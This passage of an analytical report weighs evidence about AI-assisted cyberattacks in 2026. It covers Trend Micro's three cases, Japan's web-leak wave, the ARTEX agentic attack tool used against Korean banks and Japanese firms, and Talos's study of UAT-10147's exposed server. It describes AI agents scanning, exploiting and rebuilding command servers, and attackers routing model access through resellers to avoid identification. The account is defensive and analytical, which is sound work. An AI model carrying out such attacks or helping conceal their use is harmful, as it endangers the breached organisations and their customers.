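These examples show that a low-ranked attack can still do serious harm, but not that heavier use of AI makes attacks less harmful. Case B lasted 24 days and ended before Trend Micro published. Case A's activity took place in the month of publication, so any intrusion through those validated weaknesses might have come too late to include. The operators may also have had different goals. Someone who sells access to other criminals is finished once a weakness is confirmed, and a buyer then carries out the theft elsewhere.

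The harm is also hard to compare. The owner of the geographic information server definitely lost data, while the 19 organisations in Case A may have lost nothing. But an attacker holds an orderly file on each of those organisations, and could use the files to steal from all of them or none. A fair comparison would need many attacks of similar length on similar targets, and the victims' records of what they lost.

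### Inferring AI's part from files

Trend Micro had to work out what AI did from the files operators left on their servers, and some kinds of file are much better evidence than others.

Session logs like bandcampro's are the best evidence because they record both the person's request and what the model did. AI companies can see similar exchanges for their own models. The Hacker News mentions no such conversations with a model among the files from the three environments. A command history is less informative, since a command can look the same whether a person typed it or an agent issued it.

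The configuration of an agent platform is also strong evidence. It defines the agents' roles, instructions and permitted tools, and an operator has little reason to set up 44 agents except to run them. Still, a configuration alone shows only what the operator prepared. The uniform reports in Case A show that the agents carried out validation, but not that they carried out exploitation or data theft.

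Comments and coding style are weak evidence that AI wrote a script, because their weight depends on how common AI-written scripts are, which is what researchers are trying to find out. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of AI-written scripts and 30% of human-written scripts explain every step in comments. If AI writes half of all attackers' scripts, then out of 100 scripts, 45 are commented and AI-written and 15 are commented and human-written, so a commented script has a 75% chance of being AI-written. If AI writes only a tenth of them, the numbers are 9 and 27, and the chance falls to 25%.

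Twenty heavily commented scripts from one person are closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty, because a programmer who comments heavily does so everywhere. A mixture of styles would be stronger evidence, for example if an operator's older scripts were terse and the newer ones suddenly explained everything.

Researchers can miss AI use if, for example, an operator asks a chatbot for advice on a separate laptop and then types the commands on the server by hand. "Limited AI assistance" therefore means that researchers found limited traces of AI, and the labels for Cases B and C may understate what it did. The label for Case A may instead overstate AI's role, because it rests partly on what the platform could do.

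This matters most for the order of Cases B and C. The main difference between them is that AI also helped with planning in Case B, and an operator can easily do that in a browser on another machine. If the operator in Case C used AI to plan that way, the two cases might belong in the same category. Case A's place at the top is much better supported, because neither of the other operators is known to have had a similar agent platform.

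Investigators can learn more about AI's role in an attack when they have access to the attackers' server, as the ARTEX case shows. On 14 October 2026, GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae concluded from logs on victims' systems that AI had probably carried out the attacks. Five days later, after examining the attackers' infrastructure, it confirmed this and named the tool.

In the same investigation, GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae concluded that the ARTEX attackers were preparing a separate machine for each campaign. If other attackers do the same, the ranking is less certain, because each server shows only one campaign and a group that works by hand on one server may run agents on the next. Case C seems to be an exception, since Trend Micro traced at least six campaigns from a single environment, but nobody knows whether the operator had other servers.

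Three cases cannot show how many attackers use AI, either. In November, The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reported on a much larger group of machines. Researchers are also more likely to write up a server with an agent platform on it than one with nothing unusual. Attackers who leave no server open might use AI more than careless ones because they are more skilled, or less because they do not want to leave records with an AI company. Estimating the share of attackers who use AI would also require a count of attackers' servers without it.

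Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) reports that AI appeared in more of the attacks observed in the first half of the year, and in more stages of those attacks. However, the report covers groups aligned with four regions, and most of the attackers behind Japan's web leaks remain unidentified.

### What remains open about models, regions and operators

The Hacker News reports that it has not yet been established which AI models the attackers used, how far the attacks reached into other regions, or whether the cases are connected.

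The identity of the models would matter most to investigators, who could then ask the company behind an online service for records of the requests. A model that the attacker downloaded and ran on their own machine may leave no outside record. In Japan, the models' country of origin has drawn more public attention. 村田 (2026), in *「どの国のモデルか」は本質ではない 「中国製LLMは危険な指示を実行」発言で話題の専門家に補足してもらった*, followed up with an expert who had attracted notice by saying that Chinese language models carry out dangerous instructions, and who explained that the country of origin was not the essential point. This seems right for the organisations under attack, because a default password is equally easy to exploit whichever model the attacker uses.

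Cases A and C involved organisations outside Japan, but the published targets don't reliably show where an operator did most of their work.

There is currently no evidence that the three share an operator. The closest thing to a link is the Chinese-language element that TECH+ reports in all three, but its significance depends on where the Chinese appears. Chinese in a program's menus or built-in instructions points to whoever wrote the program, who may not be the attacker. For example, judging the Russian-speaking FortiGate attacker by the origin of CyberStrikeAI could have led to the wrong country.

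Chinese in an operator's private notes, or in requests typed to a model, would be better evidence of the operator's working language. Bandcampro's everyday Russian is evidence of that kind. Even so, language doesn't establish an operator's nationality or employer. People work in Chinese in Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia as well as in China, and an attacker who expects to be found can plant phrases in another language for investigators to find.

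Shared tools are equally weak evidence that two of the three cases had the same operator. According to 村田, ARTEX's users include attackers who cooperate with the Chinese government, and attacks with the tool have appeared in several countries. Stronger evidence would be the same unpublished script on both servers, a reused password or key, or a login from a server in one case to a server in the other.

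### The argument that AI adds labour and the weaknesses stay the same

Matsukawa and Chen argue that AI lets attackers try more targets through the same old weaknesses. TrendAI has a similar view of cybercrime in general. It has not yet confirmed a case of AI creating a new kind of crime. Instead, it sees criminals industrialising existing kinds, which they can now commit faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale.

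Cases B and C fit this argument well, since all their reported entry methods were familiar long before language models. Case A supports it less directly, because The Hacker News does not say which weaknesses the agents in that case were checking. Sophos, whose observations come from more than 625,000 customer organisations, reaches much the same conclusion. It writes that attackers still have to gain a foothold, move through the network and get the data out, and that defenders can observe the routes they take. Sophos believes AI has changed how long attacks take more than how they work.

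To close off these ways in, an organisation can list everything it has on the internet, including systems that one department set up and forgot. It can change default passwords, require a second check at login, take management pages off the open internet and patch edge devices promptly despite the interruption. If someone may have copied a device's configuration file, the organisation needs to change every password in it, because a patch doesn't stop an attacker from using a leaked password. The AI platforms that interested the attackers in Case B need the same protection as any other exposed server, plus a spending limit on the model account.

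Because some attacks will succeed, TrendAI groups its advice for public web servers into dealing with vulnerabilities, containing damage, and detection and recovery. The theft of Windows credentials in Case B illustrates why containment matters.

But more attempts can increase the danger even if no weakness is new. Imagine 10,000 companies, 100 of which have left the factory password on a gateway. A scanner can list all the gateways quickly, but an attacker then has to check whether each one offers a real way in. Suppose administrators typically take a month to notice the mistake. In that time, a person who checks 20 gateways a day will get through 600 and find about six of the 100. Agents that check 1,000 a day will get through the whole list in ten days and find all 100.

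Speed causes a separate problem. Trend Micro's *自律型AIによる攻撃は始まっている* ("Attacks by autonomous AI have begun", May 2026) argues that security teams have long relied on attacks taking time. Attackers had to explore a system, adjust to its defences and wait for an expert's judgement, which gave defenders a chance to respond. The article says defenders are rapidly losing that time because AI does hours of skilled work in minutes.

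Bandcampro, a lone attacker, used AI to move the botnet's entire command-and-control system to a new server in six minutes. The information needed to run it fit in three text files totaling about five kilobytes, so the server was practically disposable. Trend Micro believes that taking down attackers' servers still works but will be less effective if attackers can rebuild faster than defenders can act. In a May paper, Hayato Sasaki (2026) of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies examined what happens when AI lets advanced attack campaigns grow in scale, and wrote that concrete cases had emerged over the previous one or two years.

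The objection is right about the danger, but that danger makes basic defences more valuable. Among the 10,000 companies in the example, changing the factory password would have protected six from the person that month and 100 from the agents. It protects a company from this particular attack at any speed. TrendAI's *戦力を増幅するAI* (2026), an account of a conference it co-hosted in Washington in July, likewise reports that attackers are taking less time to get from first access to exploitation, and that organisations with strong basic measures can still benefit from AI in their own defence.

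This reply works less well when attackers can act before defenders respond. The old remedies still apply to old weaknesses, but companies need to carry them out much faster. A company cannot install a patch before the maker releases it, and if attackers begin using a newly announced flaw within a day, a company on a sensible monthly update schedule will be exposed for weeks. Once inside, attackers can also move quickly. In the CyberStrikeAI attacks that Kaspersky investigated, the agent needed less than an hour to spread and export a database, so an alarm that somebody reads the next morning would have come too late.

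### Trend Micro's commercial interest

Trend Micro sells many of the defences that such advice calls for, including products that find exposed systems and block attempts to exploit them. On 19 October 2026, four days before it published the comparison, Trend Micro (2026) announced a programme worth up to ¥10 billion to strengthen the security of Japanese organisations "in the AI Era". The programme supports individuals and small and medium-sized businesses and comes with additional access to the AI security functions of the company's TrendAI Vision One.

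The comparison is nevertheless more restrained about AI than some of the company's other statements. In Trend Micro's *TrendAI Reports Nation State Activity in H1 2026 APT Activity Roundup* (2026), Robert McArdle, TrendAI's director of cybercrime research, described AI as no longer a side tool for attackers but "a teammate embedded in the operation itself". Trend Micro's *2026年上半期の脅威動向を分析* (2026), published in August, said that attacks at machine speed were already a reality and that defenders needed measures that worked at the same speed. In October, Matsukawa and Chen found that AI had only a supporting role in two of their three cases. Trend Micro sells protection for the AI era and had little to gain from playing AI down, which is some reason to believe their finding.

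Trend Micro's commercial interest matters more for the remedies than for the findings about the servers. Its warnings about fast AI attacks may lead customers to buy automated detection, and its warnings about basic security gaps may lead them to buy tools that look for those gaps. Small organisations can take some of the most useful steps, such as replacing default passwords, without buying either.

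## Evidence from breached companies: the autumn wave and ARTEX

Breached companies can provide evidence of what the attackers took and from whom, which is mostly missing from the attackers' servers. In Japan, this evidence comes from the companies' public announcements and, less often, from logs they let investigators examine.

### What the incident counts measure

TrendAI counted 607 incidents in the first nine months of 2026, or about 67 a month. This was more than a third higher than the 2025 rate of about 50 a month, based on 594 incidents that year.

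A narrower count, covering thefts and leaks of personal information from web systems run by Japanese organisations, rose much faster. In *相次ぐWEBシステムからの情報漏洩事案について*, 瀬治山 (Sejiyama, 2026), a researcher at the Japanese firm Macnica, found 62 cases in 2024, 84 in 2025 and 119 in 2026 up to 6 October. Organisations announced 81 of those 119 from July onwards, or about 25 a month, compared with about six a month in the first half of the year.

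When several companies announced a leak at the same supplier, 瀬治山 counted one case. This avoids one of the two problems Toshio Nawa saw in using disclosures to measure attacks. The other remains, because cases are counted by announcement date and may include older break-ins. 瀬治山 also left out ransomware, phishing against hotel booking systems and logins with passwords leaked from other services, judging that other attackers were behind them. The remaining cases are similar partly because of this selection, so their similarity is weak evidence of a common cause.

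*国内で相次ぐWebシステムからの情報漏えい* (2026), by the Japanese security company LAC, relies less on announcements because it draws on LAC's emergency centre, which organisations can consult after an attack. LAC reports that server break-ins now make up a much larger share of these consultations, and it does not regard the leaks since July as a passing problem. 三村 (2026), in *国内Web・アプリの情報漏えい公表119件、約7割が7月以降*, puts server break-ins at 52% of the centre's call-outs. 三村 also credits LAC with a count of 119 leaks, 81 of them since July. These figures match Macnica's exactly, so they probably come from the same count and are not independent confirmation.

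ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ* (2026) reports that Japan's National Cybersecurity Office also found a sharp increase in leaks in 2026, including leaks of a million records or more. The office published its findings on 26 October and raised the possibility that attackers were using AI to research targets and break in.

A count of incidents gives little idea of how much harm each one did or how long the harm lasted. ITmedia reported that a ransomware attack on part of IDCF Cloud, a Japanese cloud service, affected about 500 organisations in October. A count could include that as one incident or 500, depending on its rules. In INTERNET Watch's *「既知の脆弱性を対策すれば、AIが大きな脅威とは言いがたい」* (2026), Masakatsu Morii, an emeritus professor at Kobe University, warned that people can suffer from a leak of their personal information for years.

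The counts are therefore evidence that disclosed harm increased, but they cannot show how much of the increase AI caused. A company that announces a leak usually knows which records are at risk but may not know whether a person, a script or an AI agent took them.

### The weaknesses behind the leaks

Most companies did not explain how the attackers got in. 瀬治山 could assign a cause to only 16 of the 81 cases since July:

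| Cause given in the announcement | Cases |
|---|---|
| A flaw in shared software, such as a website management program or plug-in | 9 |
| Misused login details or an attack on passwords | 4 |
| Faulty settings or access rules on the particular site | 3 |
| Too little information to tell | 65 |

These figures don't show which weakness was most common, because four-fifths of the cases are unexplained. Some announcements described what the attackers did once they had access. They installed or ran a malicious program in 11 cases, obtained information through a database or an API in nine, and created accounts or access keys in six.

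An API, or application programming interface, lets one program request data or actions from another. When a customer of the imaginary mail-order company opens its phone app, the app uses the company's API to fetch the customer's orders. The server should check who is asking and return only the orders that person may see. If the developers forgot the check, a stranger may be able to read customers' orders without breaking any software.

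The Macnica researcher and colleagues got a clearer picture from logs and direct work on incidents than from the announcements. They saw attackers explore whole sites, using the pages and APIs normally while looking for anything that would release information. Some APIs returned more data than necessary, and some members-only functions worked for people who had not logged in. Attackers also extracted access keys from phone apps so their requests looked legitimate. In other cases they used weak administrator passwords or known software flaws.

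JPCERT/CC, which coordinates responses to computer security incidents in Japan, also warned organisations about the wave in *直近で相次いでいる国内組織における不正アクセスに関する注意喚起* (2026). According to 三村's *JPCERT/CC、国内で相次ぐ個人情報漏えいに注意喚起* (2026), JPCERT/CC confirmed that attackers were searching for known flaws, attacking APIs after analysing phone apps, and exploiting a flaw in Metabase, a program for querying databases and charting the results.

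The joint assessment found no confirmed case in which AI discovered a previously unknown flaw in shared software and attackers then exploited it. This agrees with Matsukawa and Chen's view that attackers are still looking for unlocked doors. But a missing check in a company's own API, although an old type of mistake, differs from an outdated program because nobody may know about that instance until an attacker finds it, and no supplier will issue a patch.

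Morii told INTERNET Watch that AI is not the only cause of the leaks, and that it is hard to call AI a major threat if organisations deal properly with vulnerabilities. This argument is persuasive for outdated software, since a company can follow its suppliers' announcements. It is weaker for mistakes in a company's own site, because the company first has to find them, and AI may help attackers find them sooner.

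### Why three specialists suspected AI

瀬治山 wrote the joint assessment, which Macnica published on 7 October, with two other specialists, 佐藤 (Satō) of ITOCHU Cyber & Intelligence and 長谷川 (Hasegawa) of Secure Sky Technology. ITmedia reported that they had found no log or trace that established the use of AI, but thought its use was harder to deny than to accept.

The specialists based their suspicion mainly on how much work the attacks seemed to require. Most earlier attacks on web systems used flaws in shared software or problems with login details, because one method could then work on many sites. Looking for mistakes in a particular site took more effort, since someone had to study how that site worked. In 2026 attackers were looking for such mistakes across many sites, which the specialists considered unrealistic to do by hand.

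The range of victims added to this impression. Website attackers used to concentrate on online shops, where they could steal credit card details, but recent victims included a library catalogue, a booking system for sightseeing trains and a system for refunding concert tickets. In some cases, they obtained only information that is hard to misuse by itself. 瀬治山 concluded that the attackers were probably trying any public system that held personal information, and repeating successful methods on sites with similar technology.

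AI is a good explanation for so much skilled work in so little time, but not the only possible one. Suppose, for illustration, that a specialist needs two days to examine a site and finds a usable weakness in one site out of ten. Finding weaknesses in 81 sites would then take 1,620 working days. There were about 70 working days between the start of July and 6 October, so the job would occupy about 23 specialists full time. One person could not have done it, but several criminal groups together might have. Conventional scanning software would reduce the number of specialists needed.

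The specialists also noted that attackers of all kinds already use AI routinely. This makes its use in the wave more likely but doesn't show what it did, since using AI can mean anything from asking a chatbot to explain an error message to handing an entire attack to agents. The specialists were less cautious about consequences, writing of AI bringing the search for weaknesses to machine speed and treating the number of victims as a result. Their evidence supports a strong suspicion of AI use better than it supports this claim about cause.

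Cyber Security Cloud found a more specific sign when it searched its own data for the internet addresses that the joint assessment had listed for organisations to check in their logs. Its *国内で相次ぐ不正アクセス、AIエージェントによる攻撃の可能性* (2026) reports that what appeared to be a single attacker made more than 1,200 requests from 326 addresses in about 40 minutes, and did this several times. That is around four requests per address, so a firewall that blocks any address making too many requests would probably not have blocked them.

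The attacker first tried to get past a login check with SQL injection, entering text that the site's database would run as a command. They later logged in with their own account and looked for a way to steal other customers' loyalty points. Cyber Security Cloud called this behaviour "AI agent-like" because the attacker seemed to judge each response before choosing the next step.

Speed alone would be poor evidence of AI, because an ordinary script can make 30 requests a minute. Adapting to the responses is a better sign, but a programmer can prepare a script for many responses, and a person can direct the script while it runs. An expert quoted by ITmedia also distinguished the wave from its individual cases, saying that outsiders could not establish that AI took part in a given incident, but that it would be unnatural to think attackers were not using it.

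### ARTEX and the South Korean banks

Firmer evidence came from outside Japan on the same day Macnica published. CrowdStrike reported in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) that it had identified the infrastructure behind a campaign in which an attacker stole data from South Korean financial institutions.

CrowdStrike described ARTEX as an open-source, agentic penetration testing tool developed in China, according to EconoTimes' *GMO Says ARTEX Was Used in Attacks on Japanese Companies* (2026). Like CyberStrikeAI, ARTEX is a harness that relies on a separate language model to choose each step.

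The Korean campaign mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), which summarises reporting by BleepingComputer, quotes CrowdStrike's finding that the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller. Using a reseller may make it harder for an AI company to identify the user.

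The attacker had left directories on the infrastructure open. They contained ARTEX configuration files, along with session histories and memory files from Claude Code, a programming tool in which an AI agent can write code and run commands.

The presence of Claude Code does not establish how much the Claude model contributed, though news reports often said that the attacker had used Claude. The American company Anthropic makes both, but people can run Claude Code with other companies' models. CrowdStrike found that the attacker had used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and xAI's Grok 4.6 for some sessions. Bot Mutiny points out that the model behind the other sessions is not known.

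The targets included Shinhan Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Hana Bank. The attacks exposed customers' personal data and credit card information, and some caused system outages. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) says the break-ins took place between late September and early October. Researchers linked the attacker's records to the breaches with high confidence because the targets in the records overlapped with institutions already named in news reports.

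The attacker's identity is much less certain. *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike found personal details pointing to a 26-year-old in China's Guangdong province. But CrowdStrike could not confirm the link, according to *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Three weeks after the report on the Korean banks, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described a different campaign that used ARTEX. The espionage group VAPOR PANDA had used the tool with DeepSeek and another commercial model against several high-value targets. The records from the Korean campaign showed no specific plan to profit from the attacks, so an attacker's motive cannot be inferred from the use of ARTEX.

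### How GMO traced attacks in Japan to ARTEX

GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae reported on 19 October that its investigators had found ARTEX on the infrastructure behind attacks on Japanese companies, confirming what they had suspected from the victims' logs. Daiki Fukumori led the investigation, according to Diário de Notícias' *Japão deteta utilização de ferramenta chinesa de inteligência artificial em ciberataques*.

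That infrastructure targeted about 20 Japanese companies, nine of which ran sites in the same industry. With help from outside organisations, the investigators found that almost all the targets they could observe were in Japan. GMO compared this with CrowdStrike's findings and concluded that attackers were running campaigns against one country and industry at a time.

The investigators used this idea to search for more infrastructure and found six more machines that used AI and mainly targeted Japanese companies. One focused on insurance and finance, and another on e-commerce, media and logistics. The other four targeted combinations of retail, education, printing, marketing, online shopping and digital gifts.

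GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae then checked public announcements for the companies it had confirmed as targets and found that eight had disclosed leaks in September or October 2026. It gave the information to law enforcement and did not name the companies.

The strength of the evidence differs from one link to the next:

| Link | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker used ARTEX against Japanese companies | Shown | GMO found the tool on the infrastructure behind the attacks |
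| Six more machines used AI against mainly Japanese targets | Reported by GMO | GMO has not published the evidence of AI use |
| ARTEX ran on those six machines | Not established | GMO says only that they used AI |
| Eight confirmed targets suffered leaks | Shown | The companies' own announcements |
| The attacks from these machines caused those leaks | Inferred | The same companies were targets and disclosed leaks at about the same time |
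| One group caused several of the leaks | Inferred | GMO presents this as a finding but has published no evidence about the operators |
| Attackers in Japan and South Korea used the same methods | Inferred | Both used ARTEX |
| The two campaigns had the same operator | Not established | Anyone with a copy of the tool could have run either |

The inference about the eight leaks is reasonable, because only a small fraction of Japanese companies disclosed a leak that autumn and eight matches are unlikely to be pure coincidence. But the attackers preferred sites with personal information, as did other attackers, so a company could have been on one attacker's list and lost its data to another. EconoTimes notes that GMO did not tie each leak to a specific system.

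It is also unclear how many of the eight were among the 20 or so targets of the ARTEX machine. If most were targets of the other six machines, the leaks would be evidence of harm from attacks involving AI, but not necessarily from ARTEX. GMO also has not published which steps AI performed in any of these attacks, so they can only be partly compared with Trend Micro's Case A.

The title of GMO's announcement translates roughly as "AI confirmed as the source of many of the recent intrusions", which goes further than the published figures support. Even if all eight leaks are among the 81 that Macnica counted since July, they make up only about a tenth of that total. The investigators may have seen more than they published.

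### Matching victims' logs with attackers' files

The Macnica researchers saw indiscriminate attacks, while GMO saw campaigns aimed at particular industries. These views may be compatible, since each machine could concentrate on a few industries while the machines together produced a wide variety of victims. Sites in one industry also often use similar technology, so an attacker who found a weakness in one gift site and tried the same method on others would end up with a list of sites from one industry, even if the industry did not matter to them.

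Both patterns are hard to see in a single company's logs. A typical web server log records the time of each request, the address it came from, the page or function requested and whether the server answered, but not what produced the request. If an attacker spreads requests over hundreds of addresses, the company may not realise that they come from one attacker. Requests made with a valid key taken from the company's own app can look like ordinary customer traffic.

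Attackers' files can fill many of these gaps because they may show the tools, the targets and a person's instructions. But a company on a target list, or an organisation that the agents in Case A checked, may have lost nothing. GMO has the opposite problem with its eight companies. Their leaks are public, but their connection to a particular attack is still an inference.

An investigator can link an attacker's records to a victim's by finding the same request, to the same system at the same time, in both. If the victim's database then shows a large transfer of data, that is good evidence that this attack caused the loss. GMO was well placed to find such a match because it had both victims' logs and access to attackers' infrastructure, but it has not published one. The session records from South Korea came closer because they described activity against institutions whose breaches were already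 public.

Companies can make this kind of match easier by preserving their logs. A company that deletes its old logs before researchers find the attacker's server may never learn whether the attacker got in. 瀬治山 advises organisations to check roughly the past month for sudden rises in traffic or errors and for unusual use of administrative functions. If they find anything suspicious, they should save the related logs, look further back and compare them with application and database records.

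## Other attackers' servers: how many there are and what they achieved

Attackers run many more infrastructures than the three Trend Micro examined closely. In November 2026, an international investigation led by JPCERT/CC found about 1,000 servers, online since October, that attackers may have used as bases for AI-driven attacks. The Straits Times reports that JPCERT/CC began the work with security companies abroad in early October and is tracking 600 to 700 of the servers. Most of the servers hosted AI platforms such as ARTEX.

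The servers appeared to be searching websites around the world for weaknesses and trying to steal configuration files. Ken Sajo, an analyst at JPCERT/CC, said attackers are still at an early stage of using AI and warned that "more sophisticated attacks will increase in the future".

Attackers also have a choice of tools. *JPCERT/CC、AI侵入試験ツールを悪用した攻撃を追加 相次ぐ不正アクセスの注意喚起* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that on 23 October JPCERT/CC added attempted attacks with Cairn, another AI penetration testing platform, to its alert about the autumn wave. The attackers probed public web applications and targeted WSUS servers, which distribute Microsoft software updates within an organisation. An attacker who took control of one might be able to send malware to many computers at once.

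### How researchers find the servers

A victim's network traffic can lead researchers to an attacker's server, because compromised machines contact the server for instructions. JPCERT/CC may have found some servers through reports from victims. Two of the three addresses in its 15 October post had already appeared in its alert a week earlier as sources of suspicious requests.

Researchers can also search for servers running a particular tool. A program that accepts connections from the internet often has a recognisable feature, such as the title of its login page. Some companies scan the whole internet and store the responses, so a researcher who has seen one copy of a tool can search those responses for others. Team Cymru used such data to identify CyberStrikeAI on the FortiGate attacker's server.

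Such a search misses operators who hide the login page, and it can pick up hired testers or decoys set up by other researchers. JPCERT/CC did identify AI tools on the servers it found, but some of those servers could belong to testers or be decoys, so it makes sense to call them "suspected".

The October post describes the contents of three servers in more detail. On the first, an attacker had taken apart Android apps to find the APIs they used, then checked whether those APIs could be made to fetch data from an address the attacker chose. This kind of flaw can let an outsider reach systems inside a company's network. The apps were for users outside Japan. The second server held several more apps and programs for analysing them.

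JPCERT/CC found no direct connection between the third server and the Japanese wave. The server contained files for attacking databases, mail gateways and other systems, along with signs that the attacker had tried to avoid security software. It also held web shells, small programs that let someone control a web server through a browser. The attacker seems to have placed them inside a target's network.

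JPCERT/CC confirmed that attackers in the wave had used AI to scan for known weaknesses and to attack through APIs. But the files it describes from the three servers are mostly conventional hacking tools, so they do not show how much of each attack AI carried out. The files are more useful for warning possible targets. JPCERT/CC contacts the organisations it identifies, which may not know that anyone has been probing their systems.

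### Why 1,000 servers are not 1,000 attackers

One attacker can use many servers. GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae concluded that the ARTEX attackers were preparing a separate machine for each campaign. If every operator had set up five machines since October, 1,000 servers would mean 200 operators. Several criminals can also share a server, which would raise the number of attackers.

Attackers often rent servers for a short time, and the hosting company may then give the same address to another customer. JPCERT/CC warned in its alert that the addresses it listed had been used maliciously around September and might since have passed into legitimate use. A total counted over several weeks can therefore be much larger than the number of servers attacking on any one day. Servers that have gone offline may account for some of the difference between the 1,000 found and the 600 to 700 tracked.

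Counting internet addresses would be even less reliable. The apparent single attacker that Cyber Security Cloud observed used 326 addresses in about 40 minutes.

The number of victims is even harder to estimate because the number of targets varies widely between servers. GMO's investigators found about 20 Japanese companies among the targets of one ARTEX machine, while a server belonging to the criminal group UAT-10147 held records on more than 650,000 systems. Multiplying these figures by 1,000 gives about 20,000 and more than 650 million targets, respectively, but neither total measures how many break-ins succeeded.

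The operators may also have different aims, since ARTEX's known users include the espionage group VAPOR PANDA. JPCERT/CC's count is good evidence that AI attack tools are widely used, well beyond Trend Micro's three cases. Researchers need the logs from individual servers to learn what such attacks achieve.

### UAT-10147 and its open server

UAT-10147, a Chinese-speaking group, left unusually full logs. Talos, the threat research arm of the American network equipment company Cisco, discovered the group in early 2026. It makes money by breaking into web servers to steal data and commit search engine fraud, which uses the hacked websites to push other sites up the search results. Talos found affected servers belonging to governments, universities and companies in Brazil, Bolivia, Canada, China and Vietnam.

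Talos found the group's server after noticing a compromised machine communicating with it. One file in the server's open directory listed about 170,000 web addresses, which the operator had split into 17 smaller files to speed up scanning.

In its first report, published in August, Talos described how the group ran PentestGPT, an AI penetration testing tool, on its control server and exploited a website. AI also produced a guide to one method of attack, with accompanying scripts. The guide included a record of an intrusion against a real target and corrections based on what had failed. Talos interpreted this as a move from AI-assisted scripting "toward semi-autonomous offensive orchestration". In Trend Micro's ranking, the group would probably fall between Case A and Case B.

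Talos published a much closer study of the server's contents in December. In *Countering AI with AI*, Joey Chen (2026) reports that the server held 6,360 files covering 656,857 network targets, of which 20,427 were of high interest to the group. (Joey Chen of Talos is not the Joseph C. Chen who co-wrote Trend Micro's comparison.) Much of the activity was in the Asia-Pacific region. ThreatRoundup's summary of the study, *UAT-10147’s Exposed Server Shows AI Scales Attacks, Not Success* (2026), includes Japan among the countries on the target lists.

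Talos judged that 209 of the files, about 3% of the total, had probably been made with AI. AI's share of the work could have been much larger or smaller, because many of the files were password lists, target lists and logs, which people rarely write by hand, and a single AI-written script can produce many logs. Talos described the remaining files as mixed, inconclusive or potentially AI-assisted, so some of those may also have involved AI.

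### How Talos used a language model to read the files

The server held about 15 gigabytes of data, far more than a language model can process at once. Talos first used ordinary programs to list the files, put their dates into a common format, remove duplicate addresses and match each attack script with the logs it had produced.

Trend Micro then separated confirmed events from successes that a scanner had only reported. Scanners produce false alarms, so counting every reported success would have overstated the number of break-ins.

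This preparation reduced the data to a summary of about one megabyte, which guided the model's analysis. The model explained what scripts did, linked tools to results and built timelines. Researchers then checked its findings against the original files. Talos separately ran any code the model wrote to analyse the data and recorded whether the result was correct, incorrect, interrupted or accompanied by a warning. The method came from researchers at the Universidade Federal de Campina Grande in Brazil.

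The model was good at describing what had happened and explaining why an attack had failed. It needed much more human review to judge what the group intended or would do next. Joey Chen places judgments about whether AI had written a file in this second category, because the model was more likely to draw conclusions the evidence did not support. The count of 209 AI-made files is therefore less certain than the count of machines on which an attacker's command ran, according to the logs.

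A summary 15,000 times smaller than the original data also leaves a lot out. Checking the model's findings against the files can catch false statements but is less likely to catch attacks the summary omitted, so the group could have carried out more break-ins than those confirmed.

### Which attacks worked

Three attacks using flaws that the software's makers had already fixed produced most of the confirmed successes. These figures come from ThreatRoundup's summary of the Talos study.

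| Target | Outcome |
|---|---|
| CyberPanel, a control panel for web hosting | Ran commands on 24 of 13,028 machines |
| Windows servers running PHP, a language for building websites | Ran code on 18 machines |
| cPanel, another control panel for web hosting | Reached a protected administrative interface on 19 machines; a second check confirmed command execution and password changes on six of them |
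| Redis, ThinkPHP, Drupal, Log4j and 12 flaws in WordPress plug-ins | Tried on far more systems, with few confirmed successes |
| Guessing passwords for remote access to Windows machines | Few confirmed successes |
| A 512-bit RSA encryption key | Failed to crack it in ten days |

The group could run its own commands on 48 machines, counting the CyberPanel and PHP machines and the six confirmed cPanel machines. Counting all 19 cPanel machines raises the total to 61. Both totals are approximate because the same machine could appear in more than one row.

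In many intrusions, being able to run a command is only the first step. Joey Chen found limited evidence that the group kept its access, so it may have controlled some of the 48 machines only briefly. But one machine at a hosting company can hold many customers' websites. If each of the 24 CyberPanel machines held 50 sites, the group could have reached 1,200 sites through them.

The group's failure to break the RSA key suggests that it lacked skill or computing power, and that AI tools did not make up for the gap. RSA is a widely used form of encryption whose strength depends on the length of the key. Mathematicians first broke a 512-bit key in 1999, so a capable attacker with enough computing power should be able to break one today.

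### The Vietnamese government server

Besides scanning at random, UAT-10147 put sustained effort into attacking a Vietnamese government server running ArcGIS, a commercial geographic information system. The attackers guessed passwords, tried to exploit a known Windows flaw and forged the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. They also tried to upload files where the server should not have accepted them, and to make the server fetch data for them.

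The confirmed gain was small. The group downloaded two ArcGIS packages, which contain maps and the settings needed to publish them. The packages revealed usernames, workstation names and file locations. The attackers then used the usernames for password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts to avoid the lockout that often follows repeated wrong guesses on one account. ThreatRoundup reports no confirmed login from the spraying.

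AI may have helped the group switch methods quickly, but its repeated attempts did not lead to a confirmed takeover. In Case B, attackers got into a geographic information server with its default username and password. How well the target was secured probably mattered more than how sophisticated the attack was. The two attacks involved similar software, and both groups have some connection with the Chinese language, but nothing published suggests that the groups were the same people.

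### How a low success rate can still produce many victims

The CyberPanel figures include the number of machines tried as well as the number captured, so they give a success rate. Of 13,028 machines tried, 24 were captured, or about 0.18% (one in 543).

This rate mainly reflects how few machines were still vulnerable. Even an exploit that works perfectly will fail on a patched machine. If only 24 of the 13,028 machines had been unpatched, the group would have captured every machine it could, and better AI would not have helped.

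An attacker can make up for a low success rate by trying more machines, but whether this is worthwhile depends on how long each attempt takes. A person who needed two minutes per machine would take 434 hours, or 54 eight-hour days, to try all 13,028, which is about 18 hours for each of the 24 break-ins. A program that tried ten machines a second would finish in 22 minutes, or less than a minute per break-in.

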